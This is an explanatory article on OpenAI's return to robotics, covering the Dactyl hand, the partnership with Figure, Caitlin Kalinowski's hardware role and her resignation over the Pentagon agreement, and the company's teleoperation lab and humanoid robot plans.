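# OpenAI's 2024 robotics revival and Caitlin Kalinowski's role in it

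## Why did OpenAI return to robotics in 2024?

OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020 and began hiring a second in 2024. That November it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on Meta's Orion augmented-reality glasses, for robotics and consumer hardware. She resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. In November 2026, OpenAI folded the second robotics team into its main research and applied groups, as Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026).

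OpenAI explained its return to robotics by saying that intelligence had to be developed before bodies. By 2024 it had large, general-purpose AI models for language, code and images that it thought were worth putting into a robot, and other companies had built robots to put them in. The shortage of data that had led OpenAI to close its first robotics team remained.

### The first robotics team

Robotics was one of OpenAI's earliest projects. In 2016 the company said it wanted to make a "household robot" but gave few details, Fortune (2016) reported. OpenAI also saw robotics as a good testing ground for AI in general.

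The team became known for Dactyl, a system that controlled a commercially available robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). The hand's actuators, the motors, gearing and sensors that move a robot's joints, pulled on tendons. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) had the hand turn a block in its palm to one target position after another until it dropped the block. The control program learned by trial and error, earning points for each target it reached and losing more for each drop.

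This kind of learning takes millions of attempts, far too many for a physical hand, so the researchers trained the program in a physics simulation of a hand and a block. A pool of 384 computers generated about two years of simulated practice every hour.

A simulator is always somewhat wrong. This one turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls tendons, and it treated soft contact surfaces as rigid. The difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and on real hardware is called the sim-to-real gap, and a program trained on one flawed simulator will probably fail on the real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore trained theirs on many flawed simulators at once. They varied the weight of the block and the hand's parts from half to one and a half times the measured value, changed friction by up to 30% either way, and altered lighting, textures and camera positions.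 A program that can handle all of those variations has a fair chance of working on the real hand.

A year later the same hand solved a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the variation, so that the simulations grew harder as the program improved. Ordinary solving software worked out the moves, and the hand carried them out. Using a cube with sensors inside it, the best version completed a full scramble of 26 quarter-turns in two trials out of ten, and half of one in six out of ten. When the system had to track the cube using cameras alone, it never completed the full scramble. The system had accumulated 13,000 years of simulated experience, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*.

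### Why OpenAI closed it

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who ran the team, disclosed its closure almost in passing on a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*. He said OpenAI made fast progress wherever it had plenty of data, which it lacked in robotics. The company was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn any task a person can, and pre-training now offered a more efficient route to it. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of existing material, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, before anyone trains it for a particular job. Zaremba reckoned that this gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" than the team's original plan of having robots generate their own data.

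Zaremba did not think the robotics work had failed. Had OpenAI been a robotics company, he said, it would probably have carried on.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a more practical explanation. "We started robots too early," he told Bill Gates on a podcast, adding that the team had been "dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons" (quoted in O'Brien, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, 2024). The Rubik's Cube paper by Akkaya and colleagues supports his point about tendons. Before any learning could happen, the team had to fit a larger wrist pulley, which made one tendon last more than three times as long, and new tensioners, which made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long.

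Accounts disagree about whether OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020 or 2021. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat in July 2021 that the company had decided "last October" to stop robotics research and move the team to other projects, so the decision dates from October 2020 but became public nine months later. *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group* (Oitzman, 2024) uses the later date, while *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) gives both years.

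### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, but there was no comparable archive of robot movement. A robot model needs a moment-by-moment record of camera images, joint positions and the command the robot carried out next. That record exists only if someone runs a robot and saves the data.

One way to make such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while it records the movements. This produces real-world data, but each robot needs its own operator, which limits how quickly the data can be collected. Simulation is much faster. Dactyl's simulator generated two years of practice an hour, as much as roughly 17,500 physical hands would produce running day and night.

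Simulation saves time, but a model trained in it can be much less accurate in the real world, as the Rubik's Cube paper shows. Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision model on artificial images to judge which way the cube was facing. Without random variation in the images, its average error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real photographs. With the variation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. So the gap can be closed, at least for one hand and one cube in a purpose-built cage. A kitchen is a harder setting, and in 2021 roboticists were still arguing over whether simulation would ever be enough for complex work, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021).

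On the podcast, Zaremba named two developments that might change the outlook for robotics. Somebody might find a natural way to collect robot data in bulk, or video models might become as powerful as text models already were, which would make it much easier to teach them to handle objects. But video needed orders of magnitude more computing than text, and models that large would be hard to run in real time. Asked what he would do with a robotics company of his own, Zaremba said he would pick a workable market, hire plenty of people to operate robots, collect a million recorded movements and train a model on them.

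OpenAI eventually did something close to that. Its later robotics lab employed around 100 data collectors, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation. In 2023 and early 2024, however, it tried leaving the robots to others.

### Coming back through other companies

OpenAI's return to robotics began with an investment in the Norwegian company 1X. The OpenAI Startup Fund led a $23.5 million funding round, which 1X (2023) announced in March 2023, to build humanoid robots. These have a roughly human form so that they can work in places built for people. The fund later backed two American companies, Physical Intelligence and Figure, which also makes humanoids.

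The investor in these deals was the Startup Fund, a venture fund under Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, according to eeNews Europe's *OpenAI backs Norwegian bipedal robot startup*. Its stakes were separate from whatever OpenAI spent on its own robotics research. The sums in news stories about the deals cover every investor, not just the fund. By May 2024, Figure had raised $745 million, 1X $125 million and Physical Intelligence $70 million. Most of 1X's money, for example, came from a $100 million round led by EQT Ventures, according to The Decoder's *1x Robotics raises $100 million to launch general-purpose robot*.

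On 29 February 2024, Figure announced $675 million in new funding from Jeff Bezos, Microsoft, Nvidia, the OpenAI Startup Fund and others. It also announced an agreement under which OpenAI itself would build specialised AI models for Figure's humanoid robots. The two companies did not disclose the terms. O'Brien expected the models to draw on OpenAI's existing technology, including GPT and the new video generator Sora. Figure, which was less than two years old and had no commercial product, said the deal would help its robots to "process and reason from language" and so bring them to market sooner.

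The arrangement suited OpenAI's view of what had gone wrong with its first robotics effort. Altman told Gates that the company had realized it first needed "intelligence and cognition" and could then work out how to adapt them to a body. Figure would supply the robot and repair its hardware. Sora also looked like an early version of the video model Zaremba had been waiting for, although neither company said that this was why they had signed.

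### The second robotics team

Citing three sources, Forbes broke the news on 30 May 2024 that OpenAI was hiring research engineers to rebuild the robotics group it had shut in 2020. One person "in position to know" said the team was about two months old, which would place its start around the end of March, a few weeks after the Figure agreement. OpenAI wrote in a job listing that the new hire would be "one of the first members of the team". After the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had begun hiring.

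Two anonymous sources told Forbes that OpenAI planned to supply technology for robot makers to build into their own machines, not to compete with them. OpenAI's job listing supports their account. The engineer would train models "to unlock new capabilities for our partners' robots", as quoted by Oitzman, and would also collect robotics data. Forbes's sources were unsure whether OpenAI would make hardware again.

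Several members of OpenAI's first robotics team were still at the company in senior roles. Bob McGrew had become head of research and Peter Welinder vice president of product and partnerships, according to Chang and Chen in *OpenAI revives robotics team, aiming for collaboration in the robotics industry*. When the Figure deal was announced, Welinder said that OpenAI had "always planned to come back to robotics". The claim is convenient in hindsight, though it fits with Zaremba's regret in 2021. New engineers may have been harder to find, since OpenAI was by then competing for them with other robotics companies, some of which were potential customers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024) noted.

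### Figure walks away

The partnership with Figure lasted less than a year. On 4 February 2025, Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, announced in an X post reproduced by ForkLog that the company was leaving its "Collaboration Agreement" with OpenAI after a "major breakthrough" in robot AI "built entirely in-house". Adcock argued that robot AI only works at scale if the company that builds the robot also builds the AI. Maginative's *Figure AI Ends OpenAI Partnership to Focus on In-House Robot Intelligence* reported the gist as "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware". Two days later, he added that language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become the smallest part of the problem, while the hard part was controlling a robot at high speed, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025).

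The point about control makes engineering sense, because software like Dactyl's has to suit the particular machine. Dactyl's learned program chose a movement about 12 times a second, and a simpler controller beneath it adjusted the joints about 1,000 times a second. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the program that had turned blocks in 2018 on their modified hand and updated set-up, its average fell from 18.8 successful turns to 4.0. They tentatively attributed the drop to changes in both the hand and the simulation. Ten trials is a small sample, but if new pulleys and fingertips on the same model of hand can reduce performance that much, an outside supplier that never handles the robot will have serious difficulty making its software work well.

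Adcock's two arguments do not fit together well. If language models are a commodity, a company can buy them in, and language was what Figure had said it wanted from OpenAI. The engineering supports only a narrower claim, that a robot maker should keep the fast control of its own machine in-house. Even that looks less certain than it did in early 2025. In a 2026 Nvidia study, an agent running OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts on a simulated object-handling test, against 51.0% for specialised robot models, which companies train mainly on robot data. O'Shei, who relayed the figures in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026), objected that simulated scores often do not carry over to real factories, and that a model in a distant data centre responds too slowly for the moment-to-moment work.

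The argument does help explain why OpenAI moved on to its own hardware. A supplier without robots depends on its partners for data and testing, and a partner can leave. But Figure's exit cannot have prompted the move, because OpenAI had begun hiring for robot hardware the month before. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* reported that the company was looking for engineers to work on sensors, gearboxes and motors. Figure may well have noticed that its supplier was becoming a competitor, which would have been reason enough to leave.

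Adcock also had a financial interest in the claim, because investors will pay more for a robot company that owns its AI than for one that rents it. He had a history of overstatement, too. That same month he said a "fleet" of Figure robots was already working for BMW, but Fortune (2025) found that a single robot was practising with parts at the carmaker's South Carolina plant outside working hours. Figure's valuation still rose from $2.6 billion in February 2024 to $39 billion in September 2025, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*, and the OpenAI Startup Fund invested in the September round, seven months after Figure had dropped OpenAI as a supplier.

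## What was Caitlin Kalinowski hired to do, and why did the job end in resignation?

Kalinowski joined OpenAI to help turn its AI into physical products, starting with robots. When she announced the move in November 2024, she said she would lead both robotics and consumer hardware. By the time she left in March 2026, she ran hardware and operations for the second robotics team, while others led its research and OpenAI's consumer devices. She resigned because she thought OpenAI had rushed into an agreement with the Pentagon before settling what the military could not do with its AI.

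### From MacBooks to Orion

Kalinowski is a mechanical engineer who had spent almost twenty years building consumer electronics. She worked at Apple from October 2005 to January 2013, according to a VectorShift profile that draws on filings by Axon. Axon is a police-equipment company, and she has been on its board since 2019. But she gave the dates as 2007 to 2012 in a May 2026 podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom* (2026). At Apple she worked on cooling for the MacBook Pro, then led work on several versions of the MacBook Air and on the cylindrical Mac Pro.

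She then moved to Meta, where she led virtual-reality hardware until March 2022. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus during that time, and her teams built the Rift and Quest headsets. From March 2022 to July 2024, she led the hardware team for Meta's augmented-reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view.

The result was Orion, a prototype that Meta unveiled in September 2024. It had a 70-degree field of view, seven cameras and sensors, and custom chips that let the wearer control it by voice, gaze and hand gestures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Meta's AR glasses chief*. Kalinowski said the glasses were "a bit ahead of their time". Their displays used microscopic LEDs and waveguides, which are transparent plates that carry light to the eye. Manufacturers could not yet make these parts cheaply or reliably enough for mass production.

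### What headsets have in common with robots

Kalinowski argued on the podcast that robots need much of the technology that she and others had developed for headsets. A virtual-reality headset has to track its position in a room, or the virtual scene will drift as the wearer moves. It does this with cameras and a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map of the surroundings while tracking the headset's position on it. A mobile robot needs the same ability to cross a room without hitting the furniture, along with depth sensors to measure distances. Headsets are also useful for teleoperation, since an operator can wear one to see through the robot's cameras.

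One of her stories from Meta shows how closely the mechanical and software sides of such a device depend on each other. To cut the price of the first Quest, her team reduced the number of cameras from five to four. Late in development, the head of the computer-vision team reported that the headset could not determine its position. The hardware engineers had read the specification as allowing a camera to be off by about 0.15 millimetres in either direction, while the vision team had read it as 0.15 millimetres overall. Kalinowski's team mounted the lower two cameras on a shared bracket to keep the distance between them constant. The software used that pair as its reference for the other two, and the headset still shipped on time.

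She also knew how slowly hardware develops. Programmers can rebuild and test their code every day, but a hardware team may get only four or five complete builds before mass production, and each can take three to five months. She therefore advised starting with the part most likely to fail rather than the part the engineers already know how to make. A company that had mostly made software would have had little experience working this way.

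Building headsets, however, does not prepare an engineer for some of the hardest parts of robotics, such as making a machine that can walk, lift things and avoid injuring the people around it. Kalinowski described herself as "new relatively speaking to robotics" and said she had needed to learn quickly. She looked for hires who could fill the gaps: roboticists able to design a machine from scratch, engineers from self-driving cars who understood sensors and safety, and people who had taken other products into mass production. She also valued young engineers who used AI for everything. She said AI researchers and hardware engineers often misunderstood one another because they came from such different worlds.

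### The job she announced

Kalinowski announced the new job on LinkedIn on 4 November 2024. Mather (2024) reported in *Former Meta AR glasses hardware lead joins OpenAI to lead robotics* that Kalinowski wrote she would lead OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work. At first she would focus on "robotics work and partnerships", which she hoped would "help bring AI into the physical world".

The second robotics team was then about seven months old, and OpenAI still planned to supply AI for other companies' robots. Within three months, OpenAI was recruiting engineers for its own robot hardware, and Figure had ended its partnership with the company. After that, OpenAI probably had less partnership work and more need for someone who knew how to build hardware. Kalinowski recalled that Altman wanted to work on a much larger scale than she did. Whenever they discussed something important, she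 said, he would ask, "Why not 100X or 10,000X?"

### Jony Ive and the consumer device

The consumer half of the job is harder to trace. Before Kalinowski arrived, OpenAI was working with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, on a device that his firm, LoveFrom, was developing. In September 2024, Altman said the device was still "a long way away". The Decoder speculated that Kalinowski might work with Ive, perhaps on something like Orion.

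Instead, OpenAI bought a hardware team. In May 2025 it announced its largest acquisition to date, a $6.5 billion deal for io, a startup Ive had founded (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI paid in shares. It already owned 23% of io, so the rest cost about $5 billion, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive’s AI Hardware Startup in $6.5 Billion Deal*.

OpenAI's purchase of io closed on 9 July 2025. Three of io's co-founders, Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan, joined OpenAI with around 50 engineers, designers and researchers, as ChannelNews' *OpenAI Completes Acquisition of Jony Ive's io Products* reported. Ive did not become an employee. His design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent but took charge of design across OpenAI. By March 2026 Peter Welinder, who had worked on OpenAI's first robotics team, was head of consumer hardware.

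In November 2025, Altman said that the first prototypes of OpenAI's first device were ready and that it would go on sale in less than two years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the device was a smart speaker with a camera and that OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the speaker had no screen and had parts that moved on their own, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. By August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) had reported that it was doughnut-shaped and expected to cost more than $300. OpenAI still planned to release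 it in 2027, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI expands into consumer hardware with AI-powered smart speaker plans* (2026).

There is little evidence that Kalinowski worked on the speaker. Her 2024 announcement covered consumer hardware, and a speaker with moving parts could use an engineer with her background. On the podcast, the host listed Ive among the famous people she had worked with, but he may have meant their time at Apple, and her answer did not mention Ive. When the host asked what OpenAI was building, she said she could not discuss it.

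### Was she head of robotics?

Many news stories about the resignation described Kalinowski's job as bigger than OpenAI says it was. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) described her as "head of robotics and consumer hardware", and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) used a similar title. Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) also called her "head of robotics" until Engadget corrected it on 8 March.

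OpenAI gave its own account of her role the next day, in a statement published in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). It said Kalinowski had been responsible for "hardware and operational topics" within the Robotics Division but "was not the head of all robotics", was not a researcher and had not led robotics engineering. Aditya Ramesh ran the division, and Welinder ran consumer hardware.

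OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down her role, because she had just resigned publicly over one of its most controversial decisions. But other sources describe a narrower job too. An undated profile, Fintool's *Caitlin Kalinowski*, listed her as a current "Member of Technical Staff" at OpenAI, working on AI and robotics, and did not mention consumer hardware. AI companies give that title to junior and senior people alike, so we can't infer much about her rank from it. On the day she resigned, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, wrote that OpenAI had hired her to lead hardware under Ramesh. Ramesh was a vice president of research who worked on world simulation, which uses models to predict how physical scenes unfold.

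Kalinowski's later descriptions of the job also fit OpenAI's, and she did not claim to have run the research. On LinkedIn she wrote about building and hiring for the robotics organisation, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), a republished NPR story. On the podcast she said she had been able to "help build a robotics program" and attract leading roboticists to it.

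That leaves her 2024 announcement that she would lead both areas. The consumer part of the job may well have shrunk after OpenAI bought io, whose team came with its own leaders. Her robotics role is less clear. If Goldman is right, Ramesh was above her from the start and the announcement was loosely worded, but the arrangement could also have changed during her 16 months at OpenAI. The company's statement covers who led what but gives no dates. "Head of robotics" was therefore probably wrong by March 2026, though leading hardware is still a senior job on a team that builds robots.

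### What the Pentagon agreement allowed

The agreement followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. A few hours later, Hegseth and Altman announced an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models instead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

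OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The contract let the Pentagon run OpenAI's models on classified systems for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also set three "red lines" that barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

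The contract's wording on weapons was narrower than the red line. It prohibited the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of those required it, that clause did not apply. OpenAI argued that the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing them later.

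OpenAI also relied on practical safeguards. It would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of their safety systems and have its own security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI said that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and that the contract did not allow this. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle, because a weapon that depends on a distant data centre stops working properly when it loses its connection. But a weapon with a working connection could still receive instructions from the cloud, so the contract wording matters too.

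The original surveillance terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which also left room for argument about what counted as constrained. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged the wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new kinds of legal surveillance that AI might make possible. For example, an agency might buy location records from a commercial data broker and use AI to trace people's movements.

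On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced stricter surveillance terms. Under the new terms, the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and they explicitly covered commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The published changes left the clause on autonomous weapons as it was. Some critics were still dissatisfied, and The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had raised further questions about how far it would go for the government.

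### Why Kalinowski resigned

Kalinowski announced her resignation on X and LinkedIn on 7 March, five days after the changes. She wrote that AI had "an important role in national security", but that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said the decision was "about principle, not people" and that she still had "deep respect" for Altman and the team.

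In a follow-up post, she called it "a governance concern first and foremost" and said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined". So her main complaint was about how OpenAI had made the decision. She did not say the final contract allowed either of the uses she named.

OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and that its red lines ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This addresses criticism of the terms but not Kalinowski's charge of haste, which the company's own actions support. It had to revise the surveillance wording within three days of reaching the agreement, and Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic", as Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported. Even if the revised terms were good enough, OpenAI announced the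 agreement before it had them.

The podcast interview in May helps explain why the changes did not persuade her to stay. She again criticised the speed of the decision, the way OpenAI had made it and the lack of defined guardrails. She said she could not continue working there "because you don't know what's going to happen next time". She had wanted a middle course between going along with the company and attacking it, and she hoped her example would make it easier for other employees to set their own limits. She also said she had posted the news herself because it was about to come out anyway.

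Kalinowski did not oppose military technology in general. On the podcast she argued that the United States should invest much more in drones and said it needed more companies like the weapons maker Anduril, whose founder, Palmer Luckey, is a friend of hers. She had chosen not to work for companies that make lethal technology, but was glad other people were willing to. She sits on the board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police.

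After leaving, Kalinowski said she would take some time off but remained "very focused on building responsible physical AI". An undated web page, *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*, reports that she has joined Anthropic's technical staff, but it is a weak source.

### Did the agreement involve robots?

OpenAI did not mention robots in the terms it published. The agreement covered AI models running in the cloud, and OpenAI said it would not put them on "edge devices", meaning machines that run the AI on board. Those would include a robot with an onboard model.

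Kalinowski did not suggest, when she resigned or later on the podcast, that the Pentagon had asked for robots or that OpenAI had offered them. Two months after leaving, she did point out that robot arms and military drones depend on much the same motors and suppliers, so someone in her position had reason to care about the limits OpenAI set. But she was speaking generally about the technology and did not give this as a reason for leaving.

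## What was the new robotics team building?

By autumn 2026, the second robotics team was building a humanoid robot, which Altman hoped to demonstrate in 2027. The team also had a lab where people steered robot arms to produce training data. OpenAI had not shown the humanoid publicly, so most of the evidence comes from job postings, unnamed insiders, a property record and Altman's remarks.

The job postings are the most detailed of these sources and the easiest to read too much into. If OpenAI advertises for a gear designer, it probably plans to design gears, but it may never fill the job or finish the gears.

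### The first hardware jobs

Kalinowski announced OpenAI's first robot hardware jobs on X on 10 January 2025. Two were for engineers to design the robots' sensors and moving parts. VentureBeat reported that the third was for a manager to handle the logistics of a "data-gathering lab", including making sure its contract workers had what they needed.

The following month, OpenAI opened a lab of the kind described in the third posting. The other two postings did not specify a type of robot, and OpenAI wrote that it was exploring "a broad range of robotic form factors". Maginative's *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs* interpreted the mention of limbs in the job descriptions as suggesting a humanoid, but the word could also describe a single arm on a workbench. The press had reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was considering a humanoid, but that did not mean it would build one.

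In September 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had hired researchers with experience in humanoid robots and wanted people skilled in teleoperation and simulation. Those hires are better evidence than any job posting because the researchers had already joined. OpenAI was also looking for a mechanical engineer who had worked on products made in quantities above a million. That requirement described the candidate's past work, not a production plan. It may have been a way to attract engineers from consumer electronics, since Kalinowski later told Lenny's Newsletter that "at scale" usually meant millions in her line of work.

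### Inside the San Francisco laboratory

Business Insider described the lab in January 2026, based on insiders' accounts. According to Briefly, the lab shared a building with OpenAI's finance team and had more than quadrupled in size since February 2025. Claw Times reported that about 100 data collectors worked there in three shifts around the clock, and Gizmochina reported that they worked alongside at least a dozen robotics engineers.

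Each operator used a GELLO, a 3D-printed controller that costs less than $300. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2023. A GELLO is a small copy of a robot arm, with the same joints in the same order. When the operator bends one of its joints, a sensor measures the angle and a computer moves the matching joint on the full-size arm. OpenAI used arms made by Franka, which operators guided through household tasks such as putting bread in a toaster, folding laundry and dropping a rubber duck into a cup.

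A computer saves the robot's sensor readings and the operator's commands many times a second, so making one slice of toast yields a long series of examples. Engineers usually use such recordings for imitation learning, in which a model predicts the operator's next command and the training software adjusts it to reduce its errors. They then let the model control the arm by itself and see where it fails.

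A model trained only on perfect attempts often fails after a small mistake, because the arm is now somewhere no operator ever took it and the next prediction is worse. A recording of an operator fumbling the bread and recovering can therefore be more useful than one of another flawless attempt.

OpenAI's job postings suggest that it used other methods besides imitation. OpenAI wanted a software engineer to manage data quality and build tools for testing trained models. In another posting, it sought a control engineer to help with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind Dactyl.

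If 100 collectors each worked an eight-hour shift every day, the lab would produce at most roughly 800 operator-hours a day, with about 33 people at the controls at any time. The real figure must have been lower, since people take breaks, reset the objects between attempts and spoil some recordings. Five-day weeks alone would cut the average to about 570 hours a day. Even at 800, the lab would have needed 22 days to match the two years of practice that Dactyl's simulator generated in an hour, though its data had the advantage of coming from real bread and laundry.

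OpenAI ran the work much like a factory. It advertised for an *Operations Program Manager* to track cycle time, throughput, downtime, operator productivity and data quality. It also advertised for an *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* to oversee "a large managed workforce" supplied through a services partner and extend the operation to more sites.

Insiders told Business Insider that the arms were part of a larger effort to build a humanoid. OpenAI would probably have needed to collect more data with the humanoid itself once it had one, because data from an arm fixed to a table does not cover walking or balance, and recordings from one robot are less useful for training another with different joints and hands.

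### Richmond and the search for suppliers

OpenAI told employees in December 2025 that it planned a second robotics lab in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco, and it advertised for a "robotics operator" there. On 9 March 2026, the county recorded OpenAI's lease on a warehouse of about 202,000 square feet at the Port of Richmond, Claw Times reported. The lease does not specify the building's use. A robot lab is the most likely use given the timing and location, but these do not show that one has opened.

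The warehouse's electricity supply, at more than 14,000 amps, would suit a small data centre. In its analysis *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 inferred from this that OpenAI would train models beside the robots. However, the previous tenant, the battery company Moxion Power, may have needed that supply for its own work.

In January 2026, OpenAI also asked American manufacturers for proposals to supply parts for consumer devices, robots and data centres. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) reported that the parts included silicon, motors, packaging and cooling equipment. OpenAI gave no budget or timetable. It listed gearboxes, motors and power electronics specifically for advanced robotics, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), a Chinese study of the robotics postings.

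OpenAI had not fully committed to hardware at that point. A person familiar with its strategy said none of its hardware projects were part of its core mission, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026).

### From world simulation to robots

Altman was much more open four months later, posting on 31 May 2026 that OpenAI was hiring engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society" (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). The first robots would help skilled workers build infrastructure. In the long term, Altman imagined everyone having a personal robot.

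Altman said that OpenAI's world-simulation programme had developed into OpenAI Robotics over the previous year, according to 秦 (2026) in *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道，短期内专注研发协助型机器人*. The team's early hiring suggests a different origin. Aditya Ramesh, who had created the image generator DALL-E and headed work on Sora, led the programme. It had taken in the Sora team after OpenAI shut down the video app, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*.

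Altman's account leaves out the engineers OpenAI began hiring in 2024 and the hardware group Kalinowski helped build. The team most likely grew out of two efforts, one in hardware and data collection and the other in video research, which merged under Ramesh.

To continue a video convincingly, a model has to predict that a dropped cup will fall and that a pulled sleeve will stretch. If engineers also give it a movement a robot might make, it can predict what the robot's camera would see afterwards. The robot could use those predictions to compare movements before choosing one, or to practise without an operator. But ordinary video leaves out much of what a robot needs, such as joint positions and touch, including how hard fingers are squeezing an egg.

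OpenAI's postings did not define "infrastructure". According to 虎嗅网, Business Insider reported that the early uses under consideration included data centres. 虎嗅网 saw good reasons to start there: data centres are more orderly than homes, OpenAI needs a lot of skilled labour to build and run them, and as its own first customer it could keep all the data the robots produced. The laundry-folding in San Francisco does not rule out this plan, since handling cloth is useful practice with objects that change shape.

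### The humanoid becomes official

Cross (2026) reported in *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* that OpenAI's job search returned 11 robotics-related roles in May 2026 and 27 by 19 September. These are vacancies, so they do not show how many people worked on the team. Robotics roles were also a small part of OpenAI's recruitment, making up 23 of its 734 listed openings in mid-August.

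The best-paid role, at up to $500,000, was for a machine-learning engineer to build data systems for robot training. Cross took this as a sign that data mattered more to OpenAI than the humanoid's hardware. That may be right, but machine-learning engineers earn high salaries almost everywhere, so the pay may also reflect what rivals offer.

In a TIME interview published on 26 August, Altman said OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoids, according to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*. 0dev's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Confirms Plans to Develop Humanoid and Specialized Robots* reported that OpenAI also planned robots for particular jobs. By mid-September, Altman had set 2027 as the target for a first demonstration, according to Сергеева's *OpenAI назвала дату выпуска собственного гуманоидного робота*.

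He argued for the human shape on the grounds that people had designed the world for themselves, so a robot of the same shape should fit into it. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility, cautioned in October that the shape was the easy part and might serve no purpose without the matching abilities and an understanding of the physics behind them. Parvez (2026) reported in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that Altman himself said that month that the robot's "brain" was harder to make than its body.

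These statements show that OpenAI intended to build a humanoid, but they give few details about it. As of early September, OpenAI had not disclosed the robot's design, its first use or who would assemble it, according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. Even a successful demonstration would not show that the robot was reliable. The first team's Dactyl hand, for example, could solve a Rubik's Cube, but not dependably.

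### Why design the motors?

The job postings give the best clues to the machine. OpenAI advertised for separate specialists in the overall design, gears and electromagnetics of actuators, which suggests it planned to develop its own rather than buy them ready-made. The job in its *Senior Actuator Design and Integration Engineer* posting was to develop "custom electromechanical actuators".

The attraction is control over a trade-off in how the joints are geared. An electric motor spins quickly but with little turning force, or torque, so engineers put a gearbox between the motor and the joint. Ignoring friction, a 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the torque by 100 and divides the speed by 100. It also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by 10,000 (100 squared), and anyone who bumps into the arm has to push against that inertia. A lower gear ratio makes the joint give way more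 easily, but the motor must be larger or run hotter to lift the same load.

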